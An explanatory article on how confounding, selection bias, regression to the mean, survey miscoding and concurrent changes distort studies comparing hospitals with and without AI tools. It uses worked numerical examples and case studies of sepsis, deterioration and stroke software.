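# Confounding and post hoc reasoning in comparisons of hospitals with and without AI

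## What goes wrong when hospitals with AI are compared with hospitals without it?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), mark suspicious areas on scans, draft clinicians' notes and plan staff rotas. Much of the evidence on whether these tools help comes from studies that did not assign AI at random. Researchers compare hospitals that chose to use AI with hospitals that did not, or compare one hospital's results before and after it started using AI. Confounding occurs when something else, such as a hospital's wealth, affects both the decision to use AI and the results. Post hoc reasoning, from the Latin *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"), is concluding that one event caused another because it happened first.

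Suppose a hospital switches on a sepsis alert in January, and over the next year the death rate among its sepsis patients falls from 20% to 17%. The fall may have other explanations, even if the hospital's managers credit the alert. The hospital may have hired more nurses that year, or started to record milder cases as sepsis, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. Sepsis care may have been improving everywhere, with or without alerts (a secular trend). And if the managers bought the alert because the previous year had been unusually bad, the death rate would probably have fallen anyway (regression to the mean).

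Comparing hospitals with each other can lead to a different mistake, which is to conclude that AI made hospitals better because those with AI do better. *Determinants and performance outcomes of artificial intelligence adoption* compares 941 hospital-years with AI and 941 without (a hospital-year is one hospital observed for one year). It finds that hospitals with a larger market share are strong candidates for adopting AI, and concludes that these hospitals can use it to raise their revenue, among other things. A large market share brings in revenue with or without AI, so the finding about market share is a reason to be careful with the conclusion about revenue.

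In *AI Adoption and Hospital Performance*, Aydin, Agac and colleagues (2026) scored 2,979 US hospitals from 0 to 1 according to how many of five AI uses they reported. They then related the score to admissions, patient days and costs, controlling only for bed-size category. They estimated that a hospital with all five uses had about twice the admissions (adjusted for outpatient work) and about 60% higher total expenses than a hospital in the same category with none. They describe these as associations, though they group the admissions and patient-day figures under "operational efficiency". Software that plans nurses' shifts does not double a hospital's admissions, but a busier hospital has more shifts to plan and more reason to buy the software. Controlling for size category leaves much of this difference in place because the categories are coarse, and the top one includes every hospital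 with 500 or more beds.

### The causal vocabulary

An adopter is a hospital that reports, in a given data source and year, using a given AI tool, and a non-adopter is one that does not report using it.

The counterfactual is the outcome a hospital would have had if it had made the opposite choice about AI. For the hospital with the sepsis alert, it is the death rate in the same year with the same patients and staff but no alert. Nobody can observe that rate, so every estimate of AI's effect relies on a substitute for it and is only as accurate as that substitute. A before-and-after comparison uses the hospital's own past, and a comparison between hospitals uses other hospitals.

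The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is the average difference AI made to the hospitals that adopted it. It can differ from the effect AI would have on hospitals that turned it down. For example, an overnight alert helps if a rapid-response team is on duty to act on it, but a hospital without such a team might gain nothing. Even a perfect estimate of the ATT can therefore mislead a hospital that is considering buying AI.

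A confounder affects both whether a hospital adopts AI and how well it performs. Money is the obvious candidate, because a hospital with a high operating margin (the share of operating revenue left after operating costs) can afford both AI and more nurses, and having more nurses may lower mortality even without AI.

A mediator is a step through which AI produces its effect. If the alert saves lives, it probably does so because patients get antibiotics sooner, which makes time to antibiotics a mediator. An analyst should hold confounders constant but not mediators. Someone who compares only hospitals that give antibiotics equally fast will find that the alert does little, because the comparison removes the route by which it works.

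In reverse causation, the outcome leads hospitals to adopt the AI. For example, hospitals with overcrowded emergency departments buy a tool that forecasts patient demand, and a researcher later finds that hospitals with the tool have more crowded departments. The tool looks harmful only because crowding led to the purchase.

### The selection-bias identity

Selection bias is the gap that would separate adopters from non-adopters even if no hospital used AI. Its place in a comparison follows from simple algebra. Let A1 be the average outcome of adopters, who have AI. Let A0 be the average outcome those same hospitals would have had without it, which is their counterfactual. Let N0 be the average outcome of non-adopters, who have no AI. A researcher who compares the two groups sees A1 − N0. Subtracting A0 and adding it back changes nothing, and gives

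A1 − N0 = (A1 − A0) + (A0 − N0)

or, in words,

observed difference = effect on adopters + selection bias.

This is an identity, so it holds for any sample and any outcome and requires no theory of how AI works. It does assume that one hospital's AI doesn't affect other hospitals' results, which would be false if, say, an adopter drew the easier patients away from its neighbours. The data give only the left-hand side, the observed difference, while the right-hand side has two unknowns, the effect and the selection bias. A large observed difference could therefore come from a large effect and no selection bias, no effect and a large selection bias, or anything in between.

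Suppose 200 hospitals each treat the same number of patients, and AI has no effect on mortality. In the 100 well-resourced hospitals, 10% of patients die, and in the 100 poorly resourced ones, 14% die. Eighty of the well-resourced hospitals and 20 of the poorly resourced ones adopt AI.

| | Mortality | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced hospitals | 10% | 80 | 20 |
| Poorly resourced hospitals | 14% | 20 | 80 |
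| Average mortality of the group | | 10.8% | 13.2% |

The adopters' average mortality is (80 × 10 + 20 × 14) / 100 = 10.8%. The non-adopters' average is (20 × 10 + 80 × 14) / 100 = 13.2%. Adopters' mortality is 2.4 percentage points lower, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that mortality is 18% lower at hospitals with its product. In the identity, −2.4 = 0 + (−2.4), so the whole gap is selection bias. Anyone who knew which hospitals were well resourced could see this, because adopters and non-adopters in the same row have the same mortality.

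Selection bias can also make a harmful tool look beneficial. If the AI in this example raised mortality by one percentage point at every adopter, the adopters' average would be 11.8%, still 1.4 points lower than the non-adopters' 13.2%.

Selection bias can also hide a benefit. Suppose hospitals with high mortality are more likely to adopt AI because they are under pressure to improve. If 80 of the hospitals with 14% mortality adopt it and only 20 of those with 10% mortality do, the adopters would average 13.2% mortality without AI. If AI lowers mortality by two percentage points, they average 11.2%, while the non-adopters average 10.8%. The adopters look 0.4 points worse even though AI is saving two patients in every hundred. The direction of the bias depends on which hospitals adopt AI and why, which researchers have to learn from evidence about the hospitals.

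### What "uses AI" means in the data

These calculations assume that the researcher knows which hospitals have adopted AI. For US hospitals, researchers get this information mainly from the Annual Survey and the Information Technology (IT) Supplement (now called the IT Survey) of the American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade body.

The American Hospital Association's *AHA Annual Survey* (2023), which collected data for 2022, has one question on AI, in its staffing section. Hospitals can tick any of five uses, or "None of the above": predicting staffing needs, predicting patient demand, staff scheduling, automating routine tasks, and optimizing administrative and clinical workflows. No box covers sepsis, imaging or diagnosis, so a hospital with an AI sepsis alert but no staffing software could correctly tick "None of the above".

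The labels can change again when a paper describes the data. In the data file, the staffing-needs box is the field WFAIPSN, which the codebook on the website of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, describes as "predicting staffing needs". Aydin and colleagues describe the same field as AI that supports patient safety and nursing operations, so a reader of their paper would mistake a staffing forecast for a safety tool.

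The IT Survey is much closer to what most people mean by hospital AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reprints the 2025 questions. Hospitals report whether they use machine-learning predictive models, other predictive models, or generative AI (tools that produce new text), first within the electronic health record and then outside it. They then select the applications, from sepsis prediction and image reading to billing and chatbots. The definition is wide enough that the survey's example of an "other" predictive model is APACHE IV, a statistical severity score for intensive-care patients that few clinicians would call AI. By this measure, 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025.

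A change in how AI use is defined can look like a change in what hospitals do. Richwine and colleagues report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The earlier figure appears to count only tools built into the health record, and on that narrower definition the 2025 figure is 61%. Use still grew substantially, but a good part of the reported increase comes from the broader definition.

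Surveys are also only one way to identify adopters. *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals* (Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis, 2025) applied three measures to US hospitals and found adoption rates of 27% from AHA survey answers on operational uses, 14% from employment records showing staff with AI skills, and 8% from scientific publications by researchers affiliated with the hospital. Employment records can identify hospitals that build their own tools but miss those that buy finished products, which don't require AI specialists. Publications probably identify mainly academic centres, so a study that labels hospitals by their publications would largely be comparing research hospitals with everyone else.

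Two AHA questionnaires can conflict in the same way. Chen and Yan (2025), in *Hospital Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Adoption by Neighborhood Deprivation*, linked the 2022 Annual Survey to the 2023 IT Supplement. About 73% of the hospitals used predictive models according to the IT Supplement, but none of the five workforce uses in the Annual Survey exceeded 33%. The one-year gap between the surveys explains some of the difference, but many hospitals are likely to be adopters in one survey and non-adopters in the other.

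### Blank answers

Much of the problem comes from hospitals that do not answer surveys. The 2025 IT Survey had a response rate of 55%. In *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals*, Friebel, Arnold and colleagues (2026) found that 2,290 (53%) of the 4,305 general acute care hospitals in the 2024 Annual Survey had answered at least one AI question.

An analyst can drop blank answers or count them as "no AI", and the choice changes the result a great deal. Several papers use the five AI checkboxes in the 2022 Annual Survey. *How Are US Hospitals Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, by Bin Abdul Baten, reports that 1,107 hospitals, or 18.7%, used at least one of the five. Those figures imply a total of about 5,920 hospitals, close to the whole survey population, so Bin Abdul Baten apparently counted blanks as "no AI". Aydin and colleagues instead dropped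 hospitals with missing AI or financial data, which left fewer than half of 6,193 hospitals.

| | Bin Abdul Baten | Aydin and colleagues | Chen and Yan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the calculation | about 5,920 | 2,979 | 1,703 |
| Share using AI for staff scheduling | 9.5% | 19.2% | 24% |
| Share using AI to optimize workflows | 12.9% | 25.9% | 33% |
| Implied number using AI to optimize workflows | about 760 | about 770 | about 560 |

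The first two columns contain almost the same number of hospitals that ticked the workflow box. The reported rate doubles because the denominator halves. (Chen and Yan kept only general medical and surgical hospitals, which accounts for some of the difference in their column.)

Hospitals do not leave the AI question blank at random, so how blanks are coded affects comparisons between hospitals as well as how common AI appears to be. In the data that Friebel and colleagues analysed, 58% of not-for-profit hospitals answered, against 31% of hospitals owned by private equity firms (investment firms that buy companies to resell them) and 25% of other for-profit hospitals. Among those that answered, 34.0% of not-for-profit and 31.4% of private-equity hospitals had fully integrated some AI tool. Counting every blank as a "no" lowers those raw figures to 19.6% and 9.8%, which makes not-for-profit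 hospitals seem twice as likely to use AI. When Friebel and colleagues tried this coding as a check on their adjusted models, they found a gap between the two kinds of owner that was absent from their main analysis.

Hospitals that left questions blank can make up most of a "no AI" group. *Telehealth Scale and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Tiers Across Clinical and Operational Domains* (Liu, 2026) sorts 6,173 hospitals into tiers of clinical AI use. The bottom tier combines hospitals that did not answer with hospitals that scored zero. Of its 3,441 hospitals, 91% left blank the question on how many video visits they carried out. Liu's counts imply that 89% of the hospitals that left the video-visit question blank are in the bottom AI tier, compared with 11% of those that answered it. Liu discloses the coding and interprets the tier only as "no reported AI adoption".

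The scores suggest that the low-use tier may include few hospitals that use no AI. A quarter of the hospitals in this tier score 8 or less on the eight clinical questions, which are worth up to five points each, and a quarter score 6 or less on the six operational questions. This would happen if answering "no" earned one point, in which case the tier would include some hospitals that use no AI at all. Liu's description of the scoring leaves this unclear.

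Coding non-responding hospitals as "no AI" also biases estimates of AI's effect. Suppose that adoption among the 200 hospitals no longer depends on resources, and half of the well-resourced hospitals and half of the poorly resourced ones use AI. AI still does nothing, so the true difference in mortality between adopters and non-adopters is zero. Every well-resourced hospital returns the survey, but half of the poorly resourced ones do not, regardless of whether they use AI, and the analyst codes them as "no AI". The labelled adopters are then 50 well-resourced and 25 poorly resourced hospitals, with an average mortality of 11.3%. The labelled non-adopters are 50 well-resourced and 75 poorly resourced hospitals, with an average of 12.4%. The miscoding alone makes AI appear to lower mortality by about one percentage point.

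Dropping the blanks would bring the gap back to zero in this example, but only because answering is unrelated to AI use among poorly resourced hospitals. A hospital that is proud of its new system may well be more willing to fill in the form. Richwine and colleagues deal with non-response by estimating each hospital's probability of answering from its size, ownership, teaching status, region and a few other traits, then giving more weight to the hospitals that were unlikely to answer. This corrects only for the traits in the model. They also count hospitals that answer "don't know" as non-users, which is a small version of the same coding problem, since the person who completes the form may not know what the radiology department has bought.

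### One label for many tools

Even when every hospital answers the survey, some answers are wrong, and random errors also distort the estimate. Suppose 100 adopters have a mortality of 10% and 100 otherwise identical non-adopters have 12%, so that AI truly lowers mortality by 2 points. If the survey mislabels 20 hospitals in each group, those labelled as adopters average 10.4% and those labelled as non-adopters 11.6%, and the estimated effect shrinks to 1.2 points. Random mislabelling biases a simple comparison like this towards zero. Mislabelling that depends on a hospital's resources, as the blanks above do, can bias it in either direction.

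A single yes/no label can also hide an effect when every answer is accurate. Suppose 25 of 100 adopters run a sepsis alert that lowers mortality by one percentage point, while the other 75 use AI only for staff scheduling, which has no effect on mortality. The average effect among adopters is a quarter of a point, which would be hard to detect and describes neither tool. If the label comes from the five workforce boxes of 2022, the alert may be just as common among the "non-adopters". The comparison would then show no difference, and a reader could conclude that hospital AI does not save lives, even though the data never recorded which hospitals used the alert.

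Aydin and colleagues average the boxes into a score, but this does not help, because a hospital that uses AI only to schedule staff and one that uses it only to automate routine tasks both score 0.2. Friebel and colleagues count a hospital as an adopter only if it has fully integrated a tool, so hospitals that are piloting one are in the comparison group. This rule is defensible, but if pilots already change care, it makes the two groups more alike than they should be.

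Better measures of hospitals' AI use are coming. The preprint *Clinical AI Adoption Patterns Among U.S. Hospitals* replaces the yes/no label with a graded score, with a margin of error, estimated from the stage each hospital reports for each clinical function. The American Hospital Association (2026) added follow-up questions to its 2026 IT Survey that distinguish routine use from piloting for specific tools, including a sepsis detection algorithm, a fall-risk algorithm and software that flags bleeding on head scans. Researchers can use the answers to compare hospitals that routinely use a sepsis alert with hospitals that do not. For earlier years, the national surveys have at best a single checkbox covering both sepsis and fall prediction, which doesn't distinguish pilots from routine use.

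## Is improvement after adopting AI evidence that the AI worked?

On its own it is weak evidence, as the example of the sepsis alert showed. Comparing a hospital with its own past does have one advantage over comparing it with other hospitals, which is that differences that stay fixed, such as location or teaching status, drop out. Differences over time remain:

observed change = effect of AI + change that would have happened anyway.

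As with selection bias, the data give only the left-hand side.

### Secular trends

Suppose a hospital's mortality falls by 0.1 percentage points every month, from 16% at the start to 13.6% two years later, because treatment is slowly improving everywhere. The hospital then switches on an AI tool that does nothing, and mortality keeps falling at the same pace. It averages 14.15% in the year before the switch and 12.95% in the year after, so the hospital can correctly report a fall of 1.2 points even though the tool had no effect.

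The Joint Commission's *Ascension sustains reduction in mortality across 88 hospitals with Recognize and Rescue* reports that a mortality measure covering 88 hospitals at Ascension, a US health system, improved from 0.97 in 2021 to 0.74 in 2023. The Recognize and Rescue programme may account for much of this improvement. But 2021 was a COVID-19 pandemic year, and a hospital that used it as the baseline could expect better results by 2023 even without a new programme.

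### Regression to the mean

A hospital's mortality rate in any one year reflects both chance and lasting features, such as the quality of its care. If the hospital treats 150 patients with a 12% risk of death, chance alone typically moves the yearly rate up or down by about 2.7 percentage points. Reliability is the share of the variation between hospitals' yearly rates that comes from the lasting features. If reliability is 0.6, a hospital keeps, on average, 60% of its distance from the overall mean the following year.

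Say the average mortality across hospitals is 12%, and one hospital buys AI after a year at 16%. Its expected mortality for the next year, if the AI has no effect, is

12 + 0.6 × (16 − 12) = 14.4%.

Mortality falls by 1.6 points, from 16% to 14.4%, even though the AI has no effect. If the AI did prevent one death per hundred patients, the expected rate would be 13.4% and the before-and-after estimate would be 2.6 points, more than twice the real effect. If the tool had no effect and a hospital bought it after an unusually good year of 8% mortality, the expected rate the next year would be 9.6%, and the tool would appear to have increased deaths.

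This bias arises when the bad year prompted the purchase or led an analyst to study that hospital. If the purchase date is unrelated to recent results, the year before it is as likely to be lucky as unlucky. A longer baseline also reduces the bias, and in this example three years of data would remove most of the spurious improvement. If the hospital had averaged 16% over three years instead of one, the reliability of that average would be about 0.82 (assuming that luck in one year is independent of luck in the next), and the expected rate would be 15.3%.

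### Changes made alongside the AI

Hospitals usually change other things when they install a tool. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, is a well-documented case. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a machine-learning score built into Epic's electronic health record that estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to get suddenly worse. When a patient reaches the highest-risk category, an automatic alert sends a rapid response team to the bedside.

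Nahass, Hanna and colleagues (2026) evaluated the tool in *NEJM AI*, comparing outcomes before and after implementation among 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals (Rutgers Health, *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*). The share of these patients' stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death fell by 18%, compared with the fall of about 24% implied by the unadjusted percentages. The adjustment therefore removed about a quarter of the apparent improvement, presumably because the later patients were less ill to begin with, but it could not account for differences missing from the records.

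Much else was changing in these hospitals. *RWJBarnabas Initiatives Reduce Hospital Mortality Rate by 20%* (Cheney, 2024) reports that the system's leaders analysed its mortality as the pandemic receded and decided they could improve it. They added a sepsis alert with a standard set of orders, started reviewing deaths for lessons, and worked on staffing and bed numbers in intensive care. Andy Anderson, the system's chief medical officer and a co-author of the study, said the hospitals had also standardised their rapid response teams and made sure a full one was available around the clock (Southwick, 2026, *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*). A better-staffed team could save lives even without AI, if nurses called it by telephone.

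Anderson told Cheney in June 2024 that mortality had fallen 20% over the previous two years. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the index was piloted at one hospital in May 2023 and at three more later that year, and went live across the system only in March 2024. Most of the hospitals had used it for about three months of those two years, so something other than the index must have produced a good part of the fall. The 20% figure covers mortality in general, whereas Nahass and colleagues studied high-risk patients, so it does not directly contradict their estimate. Regression to the mean is probably a minor factor in the system-wide figure, since luck largely averages out over 12 hospitals.

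Staff may also behave differently because they know someone is measuring the results, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. At RWJBarnabas, leaders from all 12 hospitals met every month to review mortality figures. Such attention can improve care on its own, and it tends to be greatest just after a launch.

The researchers attribute the lower mortality to staff education, greater awareness, alerts and automatic notifications working together, rather than to the algorithm alone. If so, the study is evidence of their combined effect, which is useful to a hospital that plans to adopt all of them. A hospital that already runs Epic and only switches on the index should not expect the same result.

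*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) studied the same index in 9,938 patients at another hospital, an academic centre where a score above a set threshold triggered an alert. Its regression discontinuity design compares patients just above the threshold with patients just below it. The two groups are almost equally ill and are in the same wards at the same time, so trends, new staff and extra attention affect both. The combined risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower for patients who crossed the threshold. This is better evidence that alerts can change patients' outcomes, though only for those near the threshold. It cannot confirm the mortality result from New Jersey, because it counts a rapid response call as a bad outcome, and at RWJBarnabas the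 calls were the treatment.

### Changes in record-keeping

Hospitals often report mortality as the ratio of observed to expected deaths. A statistical model calculates the expected number from what staff have recorded about each patient, such as age, diagnoses and other illnesses. A ratio below 1 means that fewer patients died than the model predicted.

The ratio of actual to predicted deaths can improve without any change in care. In one year, a hospital has 100 deaths and the model predicts 100, so the ratio is 1.00. The next year the hospital treats the same kinds of patients, but staff record their other illnesses more fully, and the model now predicts 110 deaths. If 100 patients die again, the ratio is 100/110, or 0.91, and the hospital can report a 9% improvement in risk-adjusted mortality.

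AI makes this problem more likely because some of the most widely used tools are meant to change the patient record. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) describes a survey of executives at 120 US health systems by the market research firm Eliciting Insights, in which 68% of systems used AI for clinical notes and 43% used it specifically to improve documentation. A system that installs a documentation tool and a deterioration alert in the same year could see its ratio fall because of the documentation tool and credit the alert.

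Raw mortality has the opposite weakness, since it ignores how ill the patients are. Becker's Hospital Review's *Improving mortality outcomes* reports that Ballad Health, another US system, cut all-cause mortality by 22% and its observed-to-expected ratio by 10% between fiscal years 2023 and 2025. If the two figures cover the same patients, expected mortality must have fallen by about 13%, and more than half of the drop in raw mortality came from a change in the patients or in how staff described them. A 2023 review by Ballad found inconsistent documentation, so better records could also account for some of the 10% fall in the ratio.

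Changes in record-keeping can also change which patients count as high-risk. The deterioration index draws on vital signs and nursing assessments, so if nurses record these more often after a launch, more patients may briefly cross the high-risk line. If a hospital had 1,000 high-risk patients and 231 deaths, adding 242 milder cases who all survive would lower the death rate from 23.1% to 18.6%, which equals the entire unadjusted fall at RWJBarnabas. There is no evidence that this happened there, and risk adjustment would correct for some of it. Comparing the number of high-risk patients per thousand admissions before and after the launch would be a simple check. The preprint *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* includes a check of this type, comparing how common sepsis was in the two periods alongside mortality and antibiotic use.

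### Two stroke rollouts

Strokes caused by a large clot are a good test for AI, because treatment is urgent and hospitals log the time of each step. Many patients arrive first at a local hospital, which scans them and sends suitable patients to a larger centre to have the clot removed. Software from Brainomix reads the scans and sends the results to doctors' phones.

*Artificial intelligence-based decision support software* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2024) examines the introduction of such software at the Royal Berkshire hospital trust in England, which started using it on 1 March 2020, just as the pandemic reached the country. The study compares 22 patients referred for clot removal in the 14 months before that date with 25 referred in the 13 months after. The average time from a patient's arrival to their departure for a larger centre fell from 141 minutes to 79. Among patients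 who had the procedure, the share living independently three months later rose from 16% to 48%.

Nagaratnam and colleagues describe several major changes to the hospital's stroke pathway besides the AI, although they write that there were none. All clinical users had mandatory face-to-face training, and radiographers had extra training. During the first wave of COVID-19, specialists began to make treatment decisions remotely for patients with suspected infection, using scans that nurses sent by WhatsApp. Before the rollout, specialists away from the hospital had to open a laptop to see a scan. Fast image-sharing saves time even if nobody reads the AI's interpretation, so the study cannot show how much of the 62 minutes came from the AI.

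The researchers argue that the pandemic should have slowed stroke care, since ambulance waits and staff sickness were rising, and so may have hidden the true benefit. This is reasonable for ambulances, but it leaves out the shift to remote decisions, which could have sped up care. The time between the larger centre accepting a patient and the patient leaving also fell, from 38 minutes to 25, although reading a scan faster doesn't directly shorten that wait. Nagaratnam and colleagues suggest that the first ambulance was more often still at the door, but they did not collect data on this.

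The result for independence is much weaker than the result for time. The percentages correspond to 3 of 19 patients before and 10 of 21 after (p = 0.046). With one fewer independent patient in the second group, the p-value would be about 0.09. Patients in the second group also had slightly milder strokes on average, and after adjustment for age and severity, the shift across the whole disability scale was not statistically significant. The researchers advise caution because of the small sample.

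*Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 970 patients who had clots removed. A Swedish region of 1.8 million people introduced Brainomix software in all its stroke hospitals at once in June 2022, and the study compares the year before with the two years after. The adjusted median time from the first scan to the start of the procedure fell from 47 minutes to 36 in the first year and 35 in the second. Almost all of the reduction came from patients who arrived at the smaller hospitals. Clinical outcomes did not change significantly, but the researchers calculated that the study could have detected only a much larger benefit than time savings of this size would produce.

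Times dropped when the software arrived and stayed down for a second year. This suggests a real effect on speed, since gains from the extra attention after a launch usually fade. But the study had no control group, and a single year of baseline data, reported as one median, cannot show whether times were already falling. The region had reorganised its stroke care in the years before the study, and the benefits may still have been spreading.

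Karlsson and colleagues also state that no other major change took place, yet the share of patients who had general anaesthesia rose from 66% to 85% over the three periods. They adjusted for this, but it shows that practice was changing. The sources of their timing data changed too. They took scan times from the hospitals' image archive before the rollout and from Brainomix servers afterwards. They timed the arrival of a map of blood flow in the brain by when it appeared in the archive before the rollout, and in the app afterwards. The map arrived one minute sooner after the rollout, which the change in timing sources could easily explain, though it is unlikely to explain a difference of 11 or 12 minutes.

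Both studies include only patients whom doctors selected for clot removal. If the software changes who gets selected, the groups before and after adoption contain different kinds of patients. In Sweden, the number of procedures rose from 298 in the first year to 378 in the third, and the study could not establish whether the software caused the increase. A national evaluation of the same software in England, covered later, included many more hospitals.

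### Returns on investment

Claims about money often rest on the same comparison. In the Eliciting Insights survey, more than half of the health systems that could quantify their return on AI reported getting back at least twice what they spent. Systems that could quantify it are probably a minority, since 80% of the more than 60 technology leaders surveyed by Qventus (2026), a company that sells AI to hospitals, said they struggled to do so. A project with an obvious payoff is easier to measure and more pleasant to report, so the systems that gave a figure are likely to be the more successful ones.

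Even an accurate revenue figure has to be compared with what would have happened without the AI. For example, a hospital might spend $1 million on AI billing software and see its revenue from the affected services rise from $50 million to $52 million. If higher payment rates would have raised revenue by 3% anyway, to $51.5 million, the software added only $500,000, half its cost. Crediting the software with the whole increase would make the return look like twice its cost.

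Few organisations seem to do this calculation. *Health plan CFOs struggle to prove AI's value* (Becker's Payer Issues) covers a Deloitte survey of 64 finance leaders, half at health systems and half at insurers. Only 18% of the organisations that had gone furthest with AI consistently measured its financial effect against defined baselines, compared with 31% of those just starting. The 18% represents about five organisations, so the gap may be noise. It is also getting harder to isolate the effect of any one tool. *Where AI Adoption Is Growing for Health Systems* (Asser, 2026) reports that half of the systems in the Eliciting Insights survey used three or more AI products, up from 30% a year earlier.

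The same mistake can lead people to conclude that AI failed. LaPointe's *Hospitals write off $132B as AI fails to move the needle* (2026) reported in November that US hospitals had lost an estimated $132 billion in a year to unpaid bills and claims that insurers ultimately refused. Losses had risen by nearly 18% even though budgets for billing technology had grown. The headline presents the rise as a failure of AI, but hospitals' software is only one influence on write-offs.

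In an earlier release, *Healthcare Provider Organizations Saw Net Revenue Losses From Final Denials*, Kodiak Solutions, whose analysis LaPointe reports, blamed insurers for the increase in denied claims. Fierce Healthcare's *Despite better cash flow, providers missed out on more revenue in 2025* reports that insured patients also owed more, 7.3% of their bills in 2025, up from 6.8%, and paid 42.4% of what they owed, down from 45.1%. The part they left unpaid therefore grew from about 3.7% of the bill to 4.2%, a rise of roughly an eighth. Without the software, write-offs might have risen by 25%, or by 15%. We can't tell from the national total, because it combines hospitals that use AI for billing with hospitals that do not. Rising denials also give hospitals a reason to buy billing software, so some of the spending may be a response to the losses.

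### When a before-and-after study is credible

The simplest improvement is a longer baseline with many time points. An interrupted time series uses such data to estimate the trend before the AI arrived, extends that trend forward and measures how far the later results depart from it. In its basic form the model is

Y = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D

where Y is the outcome in month t, T is the month the AI started, and D is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The coefficient b is the existing trend, c is the immediate jump when the AI starts, and d is the change in slope afterwards. In the first example above, where mortality was falling by 0.1 points a month, the model would find a b of −0.1 and put both c and d at zero. The simple comparison gave a fall of 1.2 points.

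Several years of monthly data also show seasonal swings and make an unusual year before the purchase easy to spot. But the method assumes that the old trend would have continued, and it cannot separate the effects of two changes that start together, such as the Royal Berkshire's software and the pandemic practices that began in the same weeks. It also needs enough patients each month. The Royal Berkshire referred fewer than two a month for clot removal, so its monthly averages would be mostly noise, whereas the Swedish region treated about 25 a month and could support such an analysis.

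To account for other changes that coincide with the launch, evaluators can compare the hospital with similar hospitals that didn't have the tool during the same months. If those hospitals improve by the same amount, the AI probably did little. Difference-in-differences, covered below, is based on this idea. RWJBarnabas's hospitals started using the index at different dates, so it could have made a similar comparison internally between hospitals that had started and those still waiting.

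A simple before-and-after study is sometimes enough, especially when the outcome was stable for a long time, the change is large and immediate, and few steps separate the tool from the outcome. At RWJBarnabas, rapid response calls rose by about half after the hospitals began sending automatic alerts to rapid response teams, and the alerts seem the best explanation. The fall in deaths is harder to attribute to them, because it depends on many more steps and on everything else that affects whether very ill patients survive. A hospital can also test a tool by switching it off for a while, where that is safe. If drafting notes takes ten minutes without the software, four with it, and ten again when it is down for a month, a long-term trend is unlikely to explain the difference.

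## Which hospitals adopt AI, and would they have done better anyway?

The selection bias that a confounder causes depends on the strength of both its links, one to adopting AI and one to patients' results. For a trait that a hospital either has or lacks, the formula is

selection bias = (p1 − p0) × g

where p1 is the share of adopters with the trait, p0 is the share of non-adopters with it, and g is the difference the trait makes to the outcome without AI. For good resources in the first example of 200 hospitals, this gives (0.8 − 0.2) × (−4) = −2.4 points, the whole gap. If p1 equals p0, or if g is zero, the trait causes no bias.

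Surveys of US hospitals give good evidence on which hospital characteristics are linked to AI adoption. Evidence on how those characteristics relate to outcomes comes mostly from research on hospitals before AI was common, so AI cannot have produced those results.

### Size, systems and records software

ONC, the US government office for health information technology, reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health record in 2024. The rate was 86% among hospitals in multi-hospital systems and 37% among independent ones. It was 96% in hospitals with at least 400 beds and 59% in those with fewer than 100. Among customers of Epic, the market-leading records company, it was 90%, compared with 50% among hospitals using other vendors. The year before, the rate was 81% among system members and 31% among independent hospitals, so the gap barely changed.

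These traits often occur together, since large hospitals tend to belong to systems and to buy Epic. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, tried to separate them using 2,562 hospitals surveyed in 2023 and 2024. System members were 48 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use machine learning or other predictive models. After adjustment for size, ownership, location, records vendor and a few other traits, the gap was 27 points, the largest in the model. Using a leading records vendor was associated with a 21-point difference, and large size with a 15-point difference.

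In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) sorted 2,174 hospitals into those already using generative AI in 2024 (31.5%), those planning to use it within a year (24.7%) and the rest. The table compares the raw gaps in using or planning to use it, calculated from their percentages, with the gaps in their regression.

| Trait | Raw gap (points) | Adjusted gap (points) |
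|---|---|---|
| Epic records rather than Oracle | +37.5 | +21.9 |
| System member rather than independent | +36.4 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| Major teaching hospital rather than non-teaching | +33.9 | +9.6 |
| At least 400 beds rather than under 100 | +29.6 | −1.5 (not significant) |
| Operating margin in the top fifth | +21.8 | +5.2 |
| Medicaid share in the top fifth | −5.9 | −4.9 |

(Medicaid is the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.)

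The right-hand column can make system membership and size look less important than they are, because the regression also controls for whether the hospital already used predictive AI, and belonging to a system is one of the main reasons a hospital does. That control removes part of the effect of system membership on generative AI adoption, just as controlling for time to antibiotics would hide the effect of a sepsis alert. An unadjusted comparison of adopters with non-adopters is subject to the gaps in the left-hand column.

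Richwine and colleagues left earlier AI use out of their model of the 2025 survey, and system membership is again a strong predictor. In that model, system members were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI and 16 points more likely to use generative AI. For hospitals using Epic, the differences were 21 and 20 points. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, system members were 43 points more likely to have developed some of it themselves, which fits the idea that a system can pay one team of data scientists and spread the cost over many hospitals.

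### Money

Friebel and colleagues cite estimates that hospital AI often costs $2.5 million to $5 million up front and takes 18 to 24 months to pay for itself. A hospital that struggles to meet its payroll can't easily wait that long.

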